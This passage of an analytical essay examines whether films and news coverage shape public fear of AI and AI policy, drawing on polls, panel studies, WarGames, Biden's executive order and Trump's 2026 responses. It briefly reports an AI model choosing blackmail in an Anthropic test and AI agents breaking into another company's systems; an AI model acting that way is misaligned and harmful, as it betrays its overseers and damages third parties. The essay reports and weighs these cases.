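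A third possibility is that people have other grounds for their fears and use fiction to express them. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, noted that films and television show many kinds of armed robot, including sympathetic ones, and asked why people cite robot uprisings in politics rather than the other stories. She answered that people cite uprisings because they already worried about the ethics of letting machines kill.

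The best evidence for this comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, held in two rounds between 2021 and 2025. None of the students were studying science or engineering. When asked to imagine a very bad future with robots and AI, many drew on films, although 45 of the 60 said they did not like science fiction. About a third used a title as shorthand, such as the student who answered, "Like the Matrix!"

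The students seldom meant this as a forecast. In a separate part of the interview, about what they expected, they usually said that milder versions of the problems in films could become real. The interviewers had mentioned robots in the question, which may have led the students to think of films. Interviews also can't show what they would have feared if they had never heard of *The Matrix*.

The students found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare or safer jobs but gave few details and mentioned hardly any films. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. That may be part of the reason, but even people who have been in a hospital where everything works find it hard to describe at length.

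## Tracking news and opinion over time

Unlike the texts and films in most experiments, real coverage goes on for months, and people choose their own newspapers. Researchers can study its effects by tracking the news and a group of readers over the same months, to see whether people whose newspapers cover AI more negatively become more pessimistic about it.

### Matching readers to their newspapers

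Brewer and colleagues asked Americans twice about their news habits, but they didn't know what each person's news had contained. In a linkage analysis, researchers estimate this by asking people which outlets they use, coding what those outlets published, and combining the two into an exposure score for each person.

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) measured the tone of Dutch news about ChatGPT. They collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that national newspapers and news sites, such as De Telegraaf, de Volkskrant and NOS, published between January and October 2023. Software translated every sentence that named ChatGPT into English and labelled it positive, neutral or negative. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to 1.

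A panel of Dutch adults reported at the start how many days a week they used each news outlet. The analysis covered four further surveys, with 1,212 people in the first and 750 in the last. To score a person's exposure before each survey, the researchers multiplied the person's days of use for each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it ran in the previous four weeks and by the average tone of those articles. They then added up the results for all outlets.

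Suppose there are only two newspapers. In four weeks, the *Courier* publishes 10 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.2, and the *Herald* publishes 20 with an average tone of +0.1. Three invented readers would score as follows:

| Reader | Days a week with each | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | *Courier* 5, *Herald* 1 | (5 × 10 × −0.2) + (1 × 20 × 0.1) | −8 |
| Ben | *Courier* 1, *Herald* 5 | (1 × 10 × −0.2) + (5 × 20 × 0.1) | +8 |
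| Carla | *Courier* 4, *Herald* 4 | (4 × 10 × −0.2) + (4 × 20 × 0.1) | 0 |

If the tone of news affects opinion, and Anna and Ben start with the same opinion of ChatGPT, Anna should think less of it than Ben does by the next survey. Carla scores 0, but so does somebody who reads neither newspaper, which is a weakness in the formula. Dubèl and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test of tone by scoring positive, neutral and negative news separately.

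### Readers learned about ChatGPT but kept their opinions

People who had seen more coverage heard about ChatGPT sooner. For this test, the researchers measured the amount of news regardless of tone. Among people who hadn't heard of ChatGPT by the previous survey, their model predicted that 49 percent of those with average exposure would have heard of it by the next, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below the average) and 54 percent of those with high exposure.

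These predictions adjust for age, education, enthusiasm for technology and several other traits, but curious people may still read more and also hear about new things from friends. The survey must also have introduced some people to ChatGPT by asking about it.

Dubèl and colleagues expected, based on moral panic theory, that both the coverage and public opinion would become more negative. The average tone of the coverage did not change, but the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose. The number of articles increased at first and then declined.

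Respondents who had heard of ChatGPT also rated whether it will make society worse or better, on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better).

| Survey in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend towards more positive views, but the averages ended almost exactly where they began. Their model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so the trend starts with the spring ratings, when opinion was at its lowest. It is safer to say that opinion dipped and then recovered. Part of the dip may have occurred because each survey added people who had only just heard of ChatGPT to the average.

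The tone of the news people saw had no detectable effect on their views. People with one standard deviation more exposure to positive news than otherwise similar people rated ChatGPT about 0.05 points higher on the seven-point scale, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The estimate for negative news was even closer to zero.

In this study, coverage seems to have made people aware of ChatGPT without shaping their opinion of it. This resembles Bernard Cohen's remark about the press, although making people aware of something is a much weaker effect than making them consider it important.

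### What the Dutch study could have missed

The exposure score is a rough estimate, because people reported their reading habits from memory, and only once. The formula also assumes that readers are equally likely to see every article in a newspaper, but someone who reads De Telegraaf every day may turn straight to the football. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. However, the same score detected the link with awareness, so it would probably have detected a large effect of tone too.

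Software coded the tone, and its labels agreed fairly well with one human coder's on 100 sentences (alpha = 0.78). But a sentence can be positive about ChatGPT and still give cause for alarm. For example, "ChatGPT writes essays so well that teachers can't spot them" is positive about the product but describes a problem for teachers. The content analysis also left out television reports and social media posts, though the study accounted for how much people used television and social media.

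A more serious limit is that the study contains little news about extinction. The researchers searched for "ChatGPT", so an article about AI ending humanity counted only if it mentioned the chatbot. The extinction statement came out at the end of May 2023, between the second and third of the four surveys, and the initial coverage of it probably fell outside the four-week windows. The data also cover only one country and end in October 2023, and the respondents came from an online panel and may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

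Dubèl and colleagues found no panic, so they could not test whether the media drive panics. They suggest that societies may have become better at dealing with new technology, or that the panic may start only once children are using chatbots heavily.

### How big a change has to be

Most evidence from later years comes from polls that ask a new sample of people the same question each time. Two samples will give slightly different answers even if nobody has changed their mind, so the first thing to check is whether chance could explain the difference.

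If two random samples of 1,000 people are asked the same question and about half of each answer yes, the standard error of each percentage is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between them is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points. Chance alone will produce a difference of more than about twice that, or 4.4 points, only one time in 20, so a smaller difference may be due to chance.

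In practice, the gap between two polls should be even bigger, because pollsters give extra weight to groups that are hard to reach, which makes the results less precise. For a sample of 2,140, the simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, but Labow reports 2.9 for the AP-NORC poll. If two samples of 1,000 lost as much precision, the gap would need to be about 6 points.

Reports of polls often treat changes within sampling error as trends. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans "increasingly believe" that the federal government won't be able to regulate AI properly. The evidence is a drop in the share who were confident that it could, from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2026. With samples of around 1,000, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

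Changes in opinion are even harder to track across different pollsters. RealClearPolling reports that 59 percent of respondents to a Fox News survey in January 2026 said AI was moving too quickly. In May the figure was 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and in late September it was 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll. Differences in recruitment and wording could account for the gaps, so the lower September figure doesn't show that the extinction warnings calmed people down.

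### September 2026, before and after

Two pollsters had asked a question about AI before Jacob Coxon's resignation and repeated it within weeks afterwards. Neither found a clear change.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll finished on 20 September, 12 days after Coxon's post. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39 percent of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. If the August sample was about as large, the threshold under the simple formula is almost 4 points, so chance could explain the 3-point rise. The figure was the highest since Ipsos began asking in March, but if Ipsos asked every month and opinion never moved, the latest of seven readings would still be the highest about one time in seven.

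About half of the respondents were unsure or gave no answer, though 69 percent of the sample said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. Many people evidently followed the story without forming an overall opinion of AI.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 percent both times.

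These results make a large shift in general attitudes unlikely. They are weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because a person can become much more worried about it and still expect AI to be useful at work. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for comparison with its question about human survival.

Some evidence points towards growing alarm. YouGov headlined its poll of 18–21 September with the claim that concerns about AI "are rising quickly", though the headline doesn't show when the rise began. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023. The figure for conservatives was 44 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2023.

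The change among liberals is too big to be chance. Even with only 300 liberals in each survey, a change of about 8 points would be statistically significant, and the rise was 19. But the rise took place over three years, so it can't show what happened in September. It also suggests that alarming news doesn't affect everyone the same way. Liberals and conservatives use different outlets and trust different politicians, and either difference could explain why only liberals changed their views.

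### The longer trend

Our World in Data points out that comparable figures over many years are rare because most surveys capture opinion only once. The most useful series for judging extinction news is YouGov's question about whether AI will cause the end of the human race. On 3 April, 46 percent of 20,810 Americans were very or somewhat concerned about this (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, the figure was 43 percent of 1,989 people (YouGov, 2023).

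The extinction statement and its headlines came between those two dates. If they frightened Americans, the fear had faded by November or something reassuring had offset it. In Britain, by contrast, YouGov (2023) found a sudden 10-point rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov linked the rise to the warnings, but much of the public also discovered ChatGPT that year. The American series began several months after ChatGPT's release, so the April figure would already include any fear the chatbot had caused.

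American concern about extinction then seems to have fallen further before rising again. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36 percent were concerned in a late 2024 survey with nearly identical wording. Later in 2025, YouGov found that the share had risen since March.

Answers to more general questions show some of the same ups and downs. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, with most of the increase in the first two years. Semafor describes a Gallup series in which attitudes improved for two years and then worsened, with the share who say AI does more harm than good rising from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good,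 Poll Finds* reports that the share who told Quinnipiac that AI does more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

The clearest increases in these series therefore came before the September warnings. They also count against the Center for Data Innovation's prediction that fear would fade as people grew used to AI. That prediction seemed right at the end of 2024, but by March 2026 pessimism and use were rising together. HotHardware reports that the share of people using AI for research rose from 37 percent to more than half in a year.

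### Jobs, chatbots and real incidents

Even a clear rise in concern after a wave of news would not show that the news caused it, because fear for jobs could also have raised it. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of workers very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent in March 2026. The belief that AI does more harm than good grew over the same months. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, up from 73 percent a year earlier. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, for their story on the AP-NORC poll. He said his main concern was losing work, including his own, to self-driving trucks, a worry he could have had without Coxon's post.

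Job fears don't explain all of the public's concern about AI. In 2025, YouGov found that more people were concerned about AI ending the human race, while the share who expected it to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen.

Personal use is another possible explanation. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Perhaps using a capable chatbot makes the danger easier to believe in. But the gap could have other causes, since younger people use AI more, and people who already find AI important may be quicker both to try it and to worry about it. It is also unclear whether use rose steadily in 2026. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share who used AI almost every day was 22 percent in February and March and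 16 percent in June and July.

The effect of a real incident is harder to separate from the effect of its news coverage. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that summer, which might reasonably have made people more worried. But nearly everyone who reacted to the attack knew about it only from reports, and a survey can't show whether a drier account of the same facts would have worried them as much.

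A linkage analysis of September 2026 would get closer to an answer than any of these polls. Pew and Annenberg both questioned members of standing panels that summer, before Coxon resigned. They could ask the same people the same questions again, along with which outlets they used in September, and then code what those outlets published. The most useful comparison would be between people whose usual outlets led with the warnings and people whose outlets led with the president calling them a hoax.

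## Evidence of effects on policy

A film or headline could change the law without changing public opinion if it influenced the right official. This is hard to prove, because officials act for many reasons and nobody can observe what they would have done without seeing it. One experiment on legislators had a proper comparison group, but it measured interest rather than votes. For particular laws and orders, the evidence consists of documents from the time and, less reliably, what officials and their aides remember.

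### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment in which a non-partisan think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Each office was randomly assigned to receive a story, expert information or, in the control group, only an introduction to the think tank. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

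Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there opened a linked story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party.

These are relative increases. If three offices in 100 responded to the control email, for example, about four in 100 would have responded to a story.

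In a later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information. However, their evidence is clicks on emailed links, and a click shows curiosity but does not show that the reader agreed or would vote for a bill. The person who clicked may also have been an aide. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, which is less interesting than most material about AI, so comparing stories with expert information is more informative than comparing either with the control.

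The experiment also didn't test fiction or alarm about extinction. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about the rivalry between the United States and China. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI responded more, which resembles the finding that newcomers at the Harvard event changed their estimates most. Researchers could learn whether the stories affected legislation by checking which of these offices later sponsored AI bills.

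Another experiment used real news but measured its effect on the public, not on legislators. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, researchers arranged for news outlets to publish stories on chosen policy areas at random times. The stories produced 13,166 additional Twitter posts over a week, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's discussion of those areas. This is good evidence that news prompts public discussion, but it does not show whether legislators act on that discussion.

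### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

The best-known case of a film influencing technology policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command and nearly starts a nuclear war. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) recounts the case using interviews and documents from the Reagan Library. President Ronald Reagan watched the film on 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday he described the plot to advisers and members of Congress and asked the country's most senior general, John Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey replied that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

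The documents complicate this account. The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), replaced a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications and continued some of the work begun under it. A CIA routing sheet survives with a September 1983 draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small working group to rewrite the 1977 directive, and the group first met on 29 August 1983, about 12 weeks after Reagan saw the film. Neither document mentions *WarGames*, though a presidential directive would be unlikely to cite a film.

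The timing fits Kaplan's account, but it would also fit a routine update of an ageing policy. The routing sheet's author warned that the draft's inclusion of "Automated Information Systems", meaning computers, "significantly changes the scope" of the old directive. Computers were also the subject of the film, so Reagan's question may explain why a telecommunications policy grew to cover them. However, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had written the draft, which gave the NSA's director a larger role. The agency may therefore have included computers to gain authority, whether or not Reagan had asked his question.

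Congress also held several days of hearings in 1983 on the Milwaukee 414s, a group of young hackers, and members of the House introduced six bills on computer crime, according to *Attacks on computers*. A House subcommittee published a report on computer security in April 1984, which GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, cited in testimony on the directive. By the time Reagan signed the directive, policymakers had real break-ins to worry about as well as a fictional one.

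The film drew on advice from Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network with many users. When the film's writers asked Ware whether their plot was plausible, he said that the real defence computer was supposed to be closed but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Vessey could answer Reagan quickly because a few scientists and intelligence officials had been thinking about the danger for more than a decade.

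New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the episode one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. That seems right if "influencing" means prompting a president to ask a question that specialists had already been working on. The documents don't show that the directive depended on the film.

### Biden and the rogue submarine killer

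President Joe Biden and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023, before Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. In the film, a rogue AI called "the Entity" sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, quote Reed as saying that, if Biden hadn't been worried about AI already, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

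This remark might seem to show that the film shaped the order, but its first half implies that Biden was already worried. The White House had also been at work for a long time:

| When | What officials did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Published a 73-page "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" |
| Spring 2023 | Reed heard three outside experts warn about tools such as ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic |
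| July 2023 | Announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies |
| Summer 2023 | Cabinet members tried out ChatGPT, and one asked it for a bioweapon |
| Early October 2023 | Biden told his cabinet that AI would affect every department |

Most of these details come from *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed. Reed put AI on a handwritten list of technology problems in the administration's first months. In Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Vice-President Kamala Harris likewise said the administration's work on AI began before generative AI captured global attention. Officials have an interest in saying they saw a problem coming, but the blueprint was published before ChatGPT came out.

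The order's contents also don't much resemble the film. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which a viewer might connect with the Entity, but it also covered privacy, civil rights, workers and labels for AI-generated content. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed for attention to present harms, and Reed said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about homemade bioweapons. Biden had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, which were presumably more vivid to him than the film.

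Reed did not link the film to any particular clause of the order. His remark is one aide's memory of the president's mood, and he shared it with reporters around the signing, when a story about Tom Cruise was likely to be well received. The film may have added some urgency, but the order would almost certainly have existed without it.

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

The one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, is easier to trace in policy debate than either film because officials quoted it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, read it out in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He added that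 people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk yet.

Politicians mentioned the statement in speeches, but its effect on their decisions is less certain. The European Union had already been debating its AI law for more than two years when von der Leyen spoke. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. All three men then signed the statement, and Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The private conversation and the public warning involved the same people and were only days apart, so the dates can't show which mattered more. Sunak also had a national motive, as he hoped to give Britain a prominent role as a hub for AI safety, according to Boak and O'Brien.

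The warning became milder when governments put it into a diplomatic text. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction. It also listed bias and privacy among the problems to address.

Harris went further in a speech in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it isn't existential for an older person to lose their health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Her speech is a small piece of evidence against the institutional version of the distraction hypothesis, since a meeting that grew partly out of fears of catastrophe gave a senior official an occasion to talk about present harms. Budgets and staff numbers would be better evidence, because a speech commits a government to very little.

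### How officials repeat a finding

The conditions of a test matter as much when an official repeats the result as when it appears in a headline. A legislator who cites the 84 percent figure from Anthropic's blackmail test also needs to mention that the testers had left the model only two options. Otherwise, the hearing will lend the figure authority without giving listeners the context to interpret it.

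Reed's worries about voice cloning show how a prediction can turn into a claim about what technology can already do. According to the profile, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues told Reed in the spring of 2023 that new tools would "soon" be able to imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. By October, Reed was telling the Associated Press that voice cloning needed only "three seconds of your voice" to produce a whole fake conversation.

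It may have been accurate, because the technology was improving quickly and Reed said that Biden had heard examples. Reed may also have got the figure from somebody else. But his remark repeated the three-second figure unchanged and did not mention how good such a copy is or how often it fools a listener, which a legislator writing a fraud law would want to know.

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "Artificial Intelligence agents going rogue" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He probably meant the attack on Hugging Face. In that sentence he blamed the agents and left out the company that was testing them, as the reports that annoyed Philip Ball had done. His proposals, however, were directed at people. He wanted the leading countries to share information about emerging risks and build a common framework for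 managing them, which would make sense whether the attack was blamed on the agents or on the company.

### American policy after September 2026

President Donald Trump responded to the extinction warnings of September 2026 within days, but not in the way most of the people giving them wanted. On 13 September, a day after Dario Amodei's essay, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as answering that "we can put guardrails" but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

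The next day, Trump called the danger a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that this was the third day in a row he had pushed back against safety rules. At the United Nations, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely.

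After meeting AI executives at the White House in late September, Trump said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would more or less police itself. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests.

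In November, Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" on AI, as long as rules did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards. Ten days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, he again opposed regulation, Business Standard reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). At the same summit, President Xi Jinping of China called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

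Trump's position changed less than these reports imply. In both September and November, he accepted guardrails in principle, except any that would help China overtake the United States. The Associated Press headlined the September remarks as playing down the need for checks, and Reuters headlined the November ones as openness to guardrails. Both headlines are fair, because his tone did change and he no longer blamed "negative forces". But a reader who saw only the headlines would think he had reversed his policy.

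The administration imposed one real restriction in this period. Days before the November summit, it moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. The measure targets a rival and does not limit how fast American companies can develop AI.

This fits the way Americans have usually argued about AI policy. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in that debate. Trump used the economic and geopolitical frames, and turned a warning about AI in general into an argument about who should own it.

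### News, lobbying, security or votes?

News coverage clearly helped put the warnings on Trump's agenda, since his first remarks answered a reporter's question about them. But those remarks are poor evidence that coverage changed his mind. This is consistent with agenda-setting theory, which holds that coverage influences which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions on those issues.

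The accord and the task force are harder to explain, because several things could have led to them:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | The warnings dominated the news three weeks earlier | Trump publicly dismissed them |
| Lobbying | Executives met Trump days before he announced the task force | They disagreed about slowing down |
| Security concerns | The director of national intelligence leads the task force | Trump may simply trust him |
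| Elections | AI was a major issue before the November midterms | Much of the anger was about data centres |

The case that lobbying shaped policy is strongest for the accord, which the companies signed and which lets them police themselves. The Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023 arose in a similar way, when Reed's office asked the companies for ideas and then worked with them on a document they might accept. But lobbying and news coverage are not fully separate causes. Some of the executives who visited Trump had also produced the September headlines, and Amodei made the same case in a published essay and in a meeting at the White House.

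Superville and Tang reported that Americans in both parties were alarmed about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, and that candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres. A task force on "super intelligence" would do little to protect water supplies, but it might show worried voters that the president was acting. Electoral pressure explains the November remark about guardrails less well, because the remark appeared after the midterms. Trump's interest in working with Democrats might instead have reflected the new Congress.

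Party loyalties may also come to matter more than they have so far, because a president who calls a risk a hoax gives legislators in both parties a reason to choose a side. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* describes early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators to study how that could change.

Public opinion alone does not explain American policy. In a December 2025 survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules. Americans preferred safety to innovation, and government authority to self-regulation by companies, whereas Trump's accord is a form of self-regulation. But they had no clear preference between national and international rules, so his speech at the United Nations didn't obviously go against their wishes.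 Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach is the least consistent with what the public wants.

They also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put somewhat less weight on safety than other people did. Most senior officials belong to that group. If they share its views, they may be less willing to support strict rules than their voters are, however frightening the news is.

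Private records would help separate the causes. The CIA released the routing sheet on Reagan's directive in 2007, 24 years after it was filled in. If the White House's papers on the Super Intelligence Force take as long, historians will not be able to read them until around 2050.

### Distorted law or a useful alarm?

Suppose that fiction and frightening news do sometimes influence law. People disagree about whether that is a bad thing.

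Critics argue that dramatic stories feature dangers chosen for their entertainment value rather than their likelihood. When Biden signed his order on AI, the policy analyst Adam Thierer complained that "dystopian narratives" and "worst-case scenarios" had largely driven AI policy, as quoted in Mahoning Matters' *'Ambitious' plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden* (2023). He wanted governments to wait for problems to appear and address them one at a time. A related worry is that rules made out of fear tend to stay, because people get used to a pause or a licensing system and come to see lifting it as risky, even if the original fear was groundless. Licences may also suit large companies that can afford the paperwork.

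Reagan's directive offers the critics some support. Congress thought it gave too much power to the NSA, which the law barred from spying on Americans, and overrode it with a law sponsored by Representative Jack Brooks of Texas. Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones. The directive's text is milder. It allowed the agency to examine government systems but told the government only to encourage, advise and assist businesses. Even so, Reagan had asked a reasonable question about hackers, and the directive he signed in response gave new responsibilities to the NSA, which had drafted it.

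The opposite view is that officials neglect dull risks and a vivid story can correct this. Ware clearly explained the weakness of computer networks in 1967, but no president asked about it until Reagan saw *WarGames* 16 years later. Nobody had to exaggerate the danger to get Reagan's attention, since Ware considered the film's method of breaking in realistic. Thierer's advice to wait for problems works well for harms that governments can repair afterwards, but badly for a nuclear war or a system that people can no longer control.

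*WarGames* favors this side because the danger turned out to be real. If a film led a president to ask about a danger that wasn't real, there would be no directive afterward, and perhaps no anecdote either. Nobody has a record of how much time officials have spent on threats from films that came to nothing.

The disagreement depends partly on what officials would do if they weren't alarmed. A frightening film may help if they would otherwise ignore the subject, but it can only worsen their judgment if they would otherwise weigh the evidence calmly. Biden's staff had been working on AI for years, so *Mission: Impossible* had little to add, whereas Reagan apparently hadn't thought about hackers at all before he saw *WarGames*.

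It also depends on what happens between the initial alarm and any new law. Reagan asked whether the film's plot was possible, and a general spent a week finding out. But the people who answered had an interest in the result, because the directive's main author, Donald Latham, had worked for the NSA and was the Pentagon's link to it. A president alarmed by AI today would face a similar difficulty, because many of the people who know most about the systems work for the companies that sell them. Independent testers could give a less self-interested answer. An expiry date on any resulting law would also meet part of the critics' objection, because legislators would have to vote again to keep the law after the film had left cinemas.
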